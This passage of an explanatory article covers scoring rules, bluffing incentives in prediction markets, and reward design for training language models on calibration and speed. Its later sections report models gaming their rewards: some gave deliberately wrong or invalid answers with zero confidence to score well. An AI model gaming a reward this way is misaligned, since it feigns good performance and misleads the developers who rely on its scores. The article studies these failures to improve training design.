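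| Third | 0.0031 | 0.0134 |
| Fourth | 0.0026 | 0.0109 |

Schoenebeck and colleagues use a version of the Brier reward that doubles these differences. Under the Brier reward, the third report earns almost four times as much as the first, so nobody wants to report first. A single "yes" signal moves the forecast only from 2% to about 8%, but a second moves it to 25% and a third to 57%, and the Brier reward pays according to the square of the movement. Under the log reward, the same forecasters would rather report first.

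Chen and Waggoner looked for a general way to design scoring rules that turn any information into substitutes, and their results were largely negative.

### Discounting

A flat bonus for early reports doesn't remove Ruth's incentive to bluff in the bridge game. She can collect the bonus by repeating the public forecast of 0.25 or by bluffing, and bluffing still earns her the most. Her best report no longer has to match her belief, because the report affects what she can earn later.

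Ban's remedy is to multiply each forecast's score by a factor k that depends on when the forecaster made it. Someone who replaces a forecast made at time t′ with one made at time t receives

k(t)·S(q, y) − k(t′)·S(p′, y).

The factor must fall over time for Ban's proofs to hold, although he calls it increasing in his introduction. He also requires scores that are never positive, such as the log reward or the negative of the Brier penalty.

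To see how this works, suppose the steel hasn't arrived and Ruth's first report implies that there is a chance a that it has. The public forecast becomes a/2, and if Sam has the permit, he raises it to a. Let the factor be 1 for the starting forecast and Ruth's first report, and k for Sam's. Ruth's expected earnings are then

0.0625 − a²/4 + k·a²/2.

The lie costs her a²/4 now and earns her k·a²/2 later, when she corrects Sam. Without discounting, k is 1 and the biggest lie earns the most. If k is below one half, any lie loses money. The threshold is the same if the steel has arrived and she pretends it hasn't.

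The fall has to come before Sam reports, because Ruth takes over his score along with his factor. Ban's condition instead uses the time of Ruth's second report, so it would be too weak if most of the fall came after Sam's report.

This discounting also pays people for doing nothing. If the public forecast is 0.25 and the factor halves, someone who just repeats the forecast earns 0.094 on average, more than Ruth earns for honestly revealing what she knows about the steel. Ban considers the effect minor because the organizer's total cost stays bounded, and suggests paying this amount automatically. But this is the same sign problem that multipliers have, and someone who can report only once may gain by waiting for the factor to fall. Ban's proof that people report promptly doesn't rule this out, because it assumes a fixed schedule of reports. With the ordinary Brier reward, which is positive,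 repeating the forecast would instead lose money, and people with only a small improvement to offer would not report.

Chen and colleagues had already suggested a simpler discount, building on work by two of them, Dimitrov and Sami. It multiplies the whole improvement by the factor at the time of the new report:

k(t)·[S(q, y) − S(p′, y)].

They say that this "reduces the opportunity for bluffing" and that the price converges to the one reflecting everybody's information. Ban objects that bluffing persists because both scores use the same factor.

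In the bridge game, the steepness of the discount matters more than this difference. Under the older scheme, a lie still costs a²/4, and it brings in a²/2 times the factor at Ruth's second report. If that factor is 0.9, the bluff earns 0.2625, so bluffing is less profitable but still pays much more than honesty. If the factor is below one half, honesty is best, just as in Ban's scheme. The older scheme also pays nothing for repeating a forecast. But Ban's theorem for many forecasters doesn't cover it, so an organizer who prefers it should check her own schedule of reports.

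The older scheme could also persuade someone to go first in the example with the 2% event, but the factor would have to fall to about 40% of its starting value by the second report and 27% by the third. Such a steep discount would leave later forecasters with little reason to work.

### Forecasts of a quantity

To find out how often discounting is necessary, Ban studies forecasts of a quantity, such as a company's earnings, by people whose errors follow a normal distribution. The answer depends on how closely their errors are correlated. If the public forecast contains no useful information at the start, the log reward makes the first forecaster honest and prompt within these ranges:

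| First forecaster's typical error | Correlation between the errors |
|---|---|
| Half her rival's | −0.37 to 0.50 |
| The same as her rival's | −0.50 to just under 1 |
| Twice her rival's | −0.59 to 0.84 |

Independent errors, which have a correlation of zero, never cause trouble. Strongly correlated errors can cause trouble by making the estimates complements, because someone who has both estimates can cancel out much of the shared error, as with the two gauge readings.

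The quadratic rule, which is the version of the Brier reward for a full probability curve, never makes honesty optimal when someone reports twice in this setting. The penalty for a wildly wrong forecast has a limit, and the limit is higher for a more confident forecast. After the rival adds her information to the lie, the public forecast is more confident, so the liar earns more by correcting it than she lost by misleading people. For some correlations small lies don't pay, but big ones still do. (This doesn't mean that repeated Brier scoring always encourages lies on yes-or-no questions. If everyone has read the same document, they will race to report what it says.)

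Discounting restores prompt, honest reporting under both rules unless the forecasters' errors are perfectly correlated, but the discount may need to be very steep. If the first forecaster's typical error is half her rival's and the market uses the log reward, then with a correlation of 0.8 the discount factor must fall to 45% of its starting value before the rival reports. It must fall to 11% with a correlation of 0.95, and to 2% with 0.99. In the example with the gauge readings, no discount is steep enough.

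An organizer rarely knows these correlations. Ban suggests basing the factor on the number of forecasts so far instead of the date, so that it falls quickly when many people are reporting and hardly at all in quiet periods. The discount matters most just after news that reaches everyone, such as a profit warning, because forecasters then have very similar private information and a lot to gain by misleading one another. Ban admits that some of this advice is speculative.

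An organizer can also get honest reports without a discount. One way is to pay everyone the score of the final forecast, which gives them all a reason to improve it. But participants then have no reason to hurry, and those who know nothing are paid as much as everyone else. Ghoneim and Williamson (2012), in *Strategy-Proof Prediction Markets*, propose markets that are truthful however traders influence one another's beliefs. Their design increases the organizer's maximum loss, and they show that no smaller increase would be enough.

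### Being first and being best

Some organizers give the speed bonus to the forecaster who answers first. If she gets it whatever number she reports, her best report is still her true belief, as long as she can't profit from misleading the others.

A bonus for answering first affects only people who think they can win it. If the bonus is worth 0.1 and Ruth would gain 0.06 by waiting for the inspection, she answers now only if doing so raises her chance of being first by more than 60 percentage points.

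A bonus for being the first to be right does depend on the report. If it goes to the first person who gave at least 0.9 to what happened, it encourages exaggeration, just as the earlier bar of 0.8 did. But if Ruth cares only about the prize and a rival has already publicly reported 0.9, she does best to report 0.1, even though she thinks the bridge will probably open. The rival will win the prize if it opens, so Ruth can win only if it doesn't.

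Prizes for the best score also encourage exaggeration, even if nobody measures speed, as in Lichtendahl and Winkler's model of two forecasters. Real competitors think about their rivals too. Witkowski and colleagues cite Andrew Landgraf, who won a 2017 contest to predict college basketball games on Kaggle, a website for machine learning competitions. He told Kaggle that he had modelled the other entrants' likely submissions as well as the games, then searched for the entry with the best chance of finishing in the top five.

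Exaggeration can help the buyer. Witkowski and colleagues cite a later paper by Lichtendahl and others showing that, in one standard model, a simple average of exaggerated forecasts is more accurate than a simple average of honest ones. But they add that more sophisticated averages, which can make good use of honest reports, usually do better than simple ones.

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no competition with a single prize can make honesty strictly best if the reports and outcomes alone determine the winner. Their solution is a lottery. With two forecasters, the first one's chance of winning is

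½·(1 + her Brier reward − her rival's Brier reward).

Suppose a forecaster believes the probability is 0.8 and her rival reports 0.9. She has a 50.5% chance of winning if she reports honestly, but only about 49.4% if she reports 0.95. The better forecaster may still lose. With many events, the organizer can hold a lottery for each one and give the prize to whoever wins the most. The most accurate forecaster then becomes almost certain to win as the number of events grows, but honesty is guaranteed only if forecasters believe the events are independent.

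The organizer of a single lottery can reward speed without weakening the incentive to report honestly. For example, she could give 10% of the chances to the first person to answer and use the formula to divide the other 90%. The 10% doesn't depend on what anyone reports, so honesty still gives each forecaster the best chance of winning. She should keep the reports sealed until everyone has answered, since otherwise people will wait to copy the first good one.

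## What happens when language models are trained on rewards for calibration and speed?

A developer can also use a scoring rule to train a language model. In *reinforcement learning*, the model writes several attempts at each question and a program scores them. The training algorithm then makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely and attempts like the low-scoring ones less likely. If exaggerated probabilities score well, training produces a model that exaggerates, whether or not the model wants the reward.

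Speed here usually means using fewer *tokens*, the short pieces of text that a model produces one at a time. It can also mean making fewer tool calls, such as web searches, or taking less time. Many current models reason in writing before they answer, sometimes for thousands of tokens, which cost money to produce.

### Scoring an answer and a confidence together

The usual reward for training on mathematics or factual questions is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lucky guess earns as much as a careful solution, so the reward gives no reason to express doubt. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had models state a confidence q along with each answer, and used the reward

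C − (q − C)²,

where C is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. A correct answer given with a confidence of 0.7 earns 0.91, and a wrong one loses 0.49.

Let p be the chance that the answer is correct. The first term doesn't depend on the stated confidence, and the second is a Brier penalty, so the best confidence to state is p. The expected reward is then

p − p(1 − p) = p².

This rises with p, so the answer most likely to be correct is also the best one to give. These are the two parts of Damani and colleagues' theorem. The second part isn't obvious, because a model can keep its Brier penalty low by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating zero confidence in it. When the researchers trained a model on the Brier term alone, it did this and ended up with perfect calibration and zero accuracy.

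For the main experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a data set whose questions require facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so that the model would often have good reason to be unsure. They measured calibration by grouping answers by stated confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group. This *calibration error* was 0.37 after ordinary training and 0.03 with the joint reward. Accuracy was almost the same, at 63.0% and 62.1% respectively. On mathematics problems, the calibration error fell from 0.26 to 0.10.

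The improvement only partly carried over to other subjects. On six data sets that the HotpotQA models hadn't trained on, the average calibration error was 0.46 after ordinary training and 0.21 with the joint reward. An error of 0.21 is still large, and the model sometimes stated high confidence in several contradictory answers.

### A bonus for fast correct answers

Suppose the developer adds a speed bonus b for a quick answer, but only if it is correct. The bonus is worth b·p on average whatever confidence the model states, so p is still the best confidence. The expected reward becomes

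p² + b·p,

which also rises with p. Among equally quick answers, the likeliest one is still best.

If the developer gives the speed bonus for any correct answer, a model can't earn it by exaggerating its confidence. If the bonus also required a stated confidence of at least 0.8, the model would have a reason to exaggerate, as forecasters do when a reward depends on a threshold. Even without a threshold, rewarding speed could inflate the stated confidence if confidence affects output length. *Verbalized Confidence Triggers Self-Verification* (2025) found that models trained to state their confidence wrote longer outputs when that confidence was low. In Damani and colleagues' format, the confidence comes after the answer, so a developer could avoid most of this problem by counting only the tokens up to the answer.

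The bonus can still make a model stop reasoning too soon, and the joint reward changes where this happens. The table shows how large the bonus for a quick correct answer must be to outweigh the benefit of longer reasoning, assuming a slow answer earns no bonus.

| Chance of being correct | Correctness reward alone | Correctness and Brier |
|---|---|---|
| 60% if quick, 70% if slow | 0.17 | 0.22 |
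| 20% if quick, 30% if slow | 0.50 | 0.25 |

With the Brier term, ten extra percentage points of accuracy add less expected reward on hard questions than on easy ones, because p² is flatter near zero. A speed bonus that worked well with the ordinary reward might therefore lead a model to give up on hard questions once the developer adds the Brier term.

### Why the log score can favour a wrong answer

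If the developer replaces the Brier penalty with the log reward, honest confidence is still best for any given answer. But the expected reward is now

p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p),

which doesn't always rise with p. It is zero when p is 0, falls to about −0.31 when p is 0.27, and becomes positive again only when p is above about 0.65. If the best available answer has a 50% chance of being correct, it earns −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0.

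Under the log penalty, a bonus for fast correct answers helps, but no finite bonus removes the problem. A bonus of 0.2 lowers the confidence at which a serious answer becomes worthwhile from 65% to about 57%. For the joint reward to favour the most likely answer at every level of confidence, the reward for correctness must be at least as large as the most by which the penalty for a correct answer can exceed the penalty for a wrong one at the same honestly stated confidence. That maximum is 1 for the Brier penalty but has no limit for the log penalty, because the log penalty for a correct answer grows without bound as the stated confidence approaches zero.

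Damani and colleagues tested the log and Brier scores with a guessing game. The model saw up to five draws from five options with unknown probabilities and had to predict the next draw, but it could also give an invalid answer. The model trained with the log score learned to give the invalid answer with zero confidence almost every time. The model trained with the Brier score was correct 34.4% of the time, with a calibration error of 0.02.

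On HotpotQA, the log-score model didn't collapse like this. Its accuracy was 59.5%, a little below the Brier model's 62.1%. Training only reinforces outputs that the model already produces sometimes, so the model may never find the loophole. The guessing game made the loophole easy to find because its instructions mentioned the invalid answer.

### How developers write length penalties

Developers more often express speed as a penalty for length. Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, give nothing for a wrong answer and

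1 − α·f(z)

for a correct one. Here z is the number of standard deviations by which the answer is longer than the average correct answer to the same question, and f(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns it into a number between 0 and 1. The developer chooses α, which must be below 1. With α at 0.4, a correct answer of average length earns 0.8. One that is a standard deviation shorter earns 0.89, and one that is a standard deviation longer earns 0.71. The comparison with other answers to the same question keeps the penalty from falling mainly on hard questions, which need more reasoning.

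The method shortened the output of a model with 7 billion parameters by about 50% on primary school arithmetic, 30% on harder mathematics and 16% on competition problems. Accuracy fell by 1% on the harder mathematics and hardly changed on the other two.

Because α is below 1, a correct answer always earns more than a wrong one in Arora and Zanette's scheme. Adding a Brier term can reverse this on average when the model is very unsure. If the length penalty is 0.2, an answer with probability p of being correct, reported truthfully, has an expected reward of p² − 0.2p, which is negative when p is between 0 and 0.2. A model whose best answer has a 15% chance of being correct would then earn more by giving a surely wrong answer with zero confidence. This result is derived from the two formulas, not from an experiment. The developer can easily prevent the problem by raising the reward for correctness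 from 1 to 1 + α, which turns the length penalty into a bonus for brevity.

Other designs differ mainly in how they treat wrong answers. *Kimi k1.5*, the technical report on a Moonshot AI model, describes a length penalty that compares each attempt with the others at the same question. According to *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping* (2025), this penalty also encourages shorter wrong answers, which may make it easier to game. *Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025) compared a length reward for all answers with one for correct answers only. Limiting the reward to correct answers gave higher accuracy and shorter outputs. When wrong answers can earn the length reward, a short wrong answer may score about as well as a long correct one, which weakens the pressure to shorten correct answers.

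Several methods from 2026 also restrict the length penalty to correct answers. *SmartThinker* (2026) estimates the best length for each question from the model's own attempts and penalizes only correct answers that exceed it. If no correct answer does, the length penalty disappears and training focuses on accuracy. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) starts with the simplest version, where a correct answer loses a fixed amount per token, and argues that combining this penalty directly with the correctness reward often makes models less accurate.

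Researchers disagree about whether shortening answers must reduce accuracy. *Implicit Compression Regularization* (2026) tested three penalty strengths and found that stronger penalties shortened answers faster but also reduced accuracy faster. *DLER* (2025), from NVIDIA, attributes the loss of accuracy to poor optimization. Its method simply cuts off answers that run too long, and it reports outputs more than 70% shorter, with better accuracy than earlier methods.

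### Does shorter reasoning harm calibration?

These results concern accuracy and length. A direct test of calibration would train the same model with and without a length penalty and compare the two versions' stated confidence, but such tests are hard to find. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) compares three kinds of length pressure, but it is about whether people can still trust and monitor the written reasoning.

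The closest evidence comes from shortening the output of a model after training. Damani and colleagues' model normally writes a short analysis of what could be wrong with its answer before stating its confidence. They compared its performance on HotpotQA with and without that analysis:

| Training reward | Analysis of doubts | Tokens | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness and Brier | Yes | 249 | 62.1% | 0.03 |
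| Correctness and Brier | No | 113 | 61.7% | 0.09 |
| Correctness only | Yes | 224 | 62.3% | 0.34 |
| Correctness only | No | 92 | 63.0% | 0.37 |

Leaving out the analysis cut token use by more than half but tripled the calibration error. The model was still far better calibrated than either version trained only on correctness. On the six other data sets, the calibration error rose from 0.21 to 0.26.

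A speed bonus could easily train the model to drop this analysis. The analysis raises the joint reward by only about 0.02, through small improvements in accuracy and Brier penalty. If the short version earned an extra 0.04 or so whenever it was correct, the model would get more reward by leaving the analysis out. A developer who looked only at accuracy would hardly notice the change.

Other experiments suggest that less reasoning can improve calibration. *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025) asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to judge how confident experts were in statements about climate science. The model overstated their confidence by 6% with no reasoning tokens and by 21.3% with 384. On statements from the International Agency for Research on Cancer, the overstatement rose from 15.6% to 35.6% with 320 tokens. These figures measure agreement with expert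 ratings, not how often the statements turned out to be true.

*Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) examined questions that models answered wrongly at every level of reasoning. On these questions, calibration error rose as the models reasoned more, by 7 percentage points for OpenAI's o3-mini and 2 for Anthropic's Claude. Any confidence in a wrong answer counts as overconfidence, so we can't infer from these questions how calibration changed across all questions.

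The experiments don't contradict one another, because the models used the extra tokens differently. Damani and colleagues' model used them to look for mistakes, while the others used them for general reasoning, which may have built a stronger case for the first answer. None of the experiments trained a model to be brief.

### Dividing by the spread

The training algorithm can also distort reports, even when the reward is proper. *Group Relative Policy Optimization* (GRPO), which many developers use, takes a group of attempts at each question, subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The subtraction doesn't distort forecasts, but the division can push them towards 0 or 1, because all the attempts at a forecasting question share the same outcome and their rewards may be more spread out after one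 outcome than after the other.

Suppose an event has a probability of 0.7, and the model makes two attempts at forecasting it, reporting 0.65 and 0.75. Their Brier rewards are:

| | Report of 0.65 | Report of 0.75 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event happens | 0.8775 | 0.9375 | 0.06 in favour of 0.75 |
| Event doesn't happen | 0.5775 | 0.4375 | 0.14 in favour of 0.65 |

Weighted by their probabilities, the differences are 0.7 × 0.06 and 0.3 × 0.14, which both equal 0.042. The two reports therefore have the same expected reward, as they should, since they are equally far from 0.7. But GRPO divides each difference by the spread of the rewards in that case, which turns both into a difference of 2. The higher report then scores better 70% of the time and worse 30% of the time, by the same amount, so training raises the forecast.

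The same thing happens with the log reward or any other smooth, strictly proper score. When the reports in a group are close together, dividing by the spread of the rewards removes the size of the penalty for an error and leaves only the error's direction. The expected gain from a higher report is then proportional to 2p − 1, as under the improper linear reward.

The division also acts as a multiplier that depends on the outcome. When reports are near 0.7, it gives "yes" 7/3 times the weight of "no", so the tilted belief is about 0.84. Once reports move to 0.84, the weights become more unequal and the tilted belief rises to 0.93, then to 0.97, and so on until it reaches 1.

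In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) found this pattern in an experiment with artificial data. They created 10,000 questions in 20 categories, each with its own probability of "yes", and used the log reward to train a very simple model to choose a forecast between 0.01 and 0.99. With GRPO, the model ended up reporting 0.99 for every category with a true probability above one half and 0.01 for every category below it. When they removed GRPO's division by the spread of the rewards, the calibration error fell from 0.239 to 0.002. Two other common algorithms that don't divide by the spread also produced well-calibrated models.

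They then trained Qwen3-4B to predict whether reducing a gene's activity would have a strong effect in a laboratory experiment. The calibration error was 0.292 with GRPO and 0.036 without the division. Both versions were about equally accurate at predicting whether a strong effect was more likely than not, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the calibration problem.

Bereket and Leskovec explain the distortion with the same unequal weights, which they write as 1/σ₁ and 1/σ₀, where σ₁ and σ₀ are the spreads of the rewards after "yes" and "no". They found almost no distortion while the model's reports were scattered evenly over the scale, because the two spreads are then equal. The pressure towards 0 or 1 appears once the reports start to cluster. For the Brier reward they only calculated the effect and didn't train a model, but a forecasting experiment described below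 did train one.

### How a speed bonus changes the spread

A speed bonus unrelated to the report or the outcome is normally harmless, but not under GRPO, because it increases the standard deviation of rewards that the algorithm divides by. The following derivation, which is not an experimental result, shows the effect for a large group of attempts with similar reports, assuming the speed bonus is unrelated to the report within the group.

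Let the reports be close to q with a standard deviation of s, and let the speed bonuses have a standard deviation of v. Under the Brier reward, the total spreads after "yes" and "no" are

σ₁ = √[4(1 − q)²s² + v²] and σ₀ = √[4q²s² + v²].

Training pushes the reports up or down until

p(1 − q)/σ₁ = (1 − p)q/σ₀.

If all attempts are equally fast, v is zero and the reports go to 0 or 1, as before. As v grows, the two spreads become more alike and the reports settle closer to the belief, so this kind of bonus reduces GRPO's distortion. But the bonus also makes up a growing share of the reward after the division, so training mostly shortens the answers and adjusts the forecasts less.

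A bonus paid only when the report is on the right side of one half behaves differently. If the reports are all above one half, the bonus adds to the spread when the event happens and not when it doesn't. It therefore lowers the weight on "yes". The table shows where the reports settle when p is 0.7:

| Spread of the speed bonuses | Bonus for every answer | Bonus only on the right side |
|---|---|---|
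| Zero | 1 | 1 |
| Half the spread of the reports | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Equal to the spread of the reports | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| Twice the spread of the reports | 0.74 | 0.53 |

In the last row, the gated bonus makes the model too cautious instead of too confident, although the same bonus is safe at any size without the division. Speed bonuses that typically differ by only 0.1 are enough to cause this if the reports in a group typically differ by 0.05. The points where the model settles also move during training, because the spreads of both the reports and the lengths change.

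The simplest remedy is to leave out the division, as Damani and colleagues did. A developer who needs normalization to keep training stable could divide by the spread over a whole batch of questions, as *DLER* does in its length-penalty recipe. One question's outcome hardly affects the spread of a large batch, so "yes" and "no" should get almost the same weight.

### Rewards for training forecasters

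In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 questions from the prediction market Polymarket. The model read news headlines from before a chosen date and gave a probability, and its reward was minus the Brier penalty. With standard GRPO, 39.3% of its forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, and many were exactly 0 or 1. Without GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the rewards, only 7.9% were that extreme. This matches the derivation for the Brier reward, though some of the difference may come from variation between training runs.

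Removing the division caused some of the model's answers to drift into gibberish or switch between English and Chinese. The researchers added penalties for this and for missing explanations, along with limits on length. They then trained the model on another 100,000 questions generated by a program. The table shows results on 1,265 later Polymarket questions. The best results came from training with ReMax, an algorithm that subtracts a baseline from each reward and doesn't divide by the spread, and taking the median of seven forecasts for each question.

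| Forecaster | Average Brier penalty | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Model before training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| GRPO without the division | 0.192 | 0.054 |
| ReMax, seven forecasts | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| Polymarket prices | 0.151 | 0.043 |

Training brought the small model level with o1 or slightly ahead of it, but the market was still much more accurate than either.

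Later projects mostly keep the Brier score. *Do Your Own Research* (2026) uses the Brier reward to train a model that searches the web before forecasting but has no access to market prices. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) describes a model trained on tens of thousands of questions generated from news stories, with a reward for accuracy added to the Brier score. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) warns that prolonged training on outcomes can push forecasts towards 0% or 100%, and suggests stopping early as one protection.

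*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) computes rewards from market prices instead of outcomes. It treats the market price as the true probability and gives each report the average log reward it would earn at that probability, so reporting the market price earns the highest reward. GRPO's division should do no harm here, because every attempt is scored against the same known price and the spread of rewards doesn't depend on the outcome. But the model also learns to reproduce the market's mistakes.

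Questions that resolve early can also bias training. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that if a test on past events includes only questions that have already resolved, a question about whether something will happen before 2036 must have the answer "yes". They found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one data set had resolved early. Turtel and colleagues kept such questions out of their test set by using only questions whose scheduled closing date had passed, but they don't describe doing the same for their training set. If the training set included questions that resolved "yes" early but not similar questions that were still open, the model would have learned to overstate the chance of "yes".

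*FutureWorld* (2026) trains on live questions instead. It generates about 2,000 a day, stores the model's forecasts, and computes the rewards when the answers arrive. To avoid learning from the early "yes" answers first, a live system would have to wait until each question's scheduled closing date, which would slow training.

None of these projects adds a reward for speed. The length limits in Turtel and colleagues' training come closest, but they were meant to keep the model's output readable. We know of no published test that combines a speed term with a proper score on real forecasts, although this fast-growing literature may contain one. A group that already trains forecasters could run such a test fairly easily. They could take a model like the one in *Do Your Own Research*, add a small bonus for each web search it doesn't use, and train it with and without GRPO's division. They would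 need to compare calibration among forecasts that used similar numbers of searches, since otherwise they couldn't tell a distorted report from a poorly informed one.
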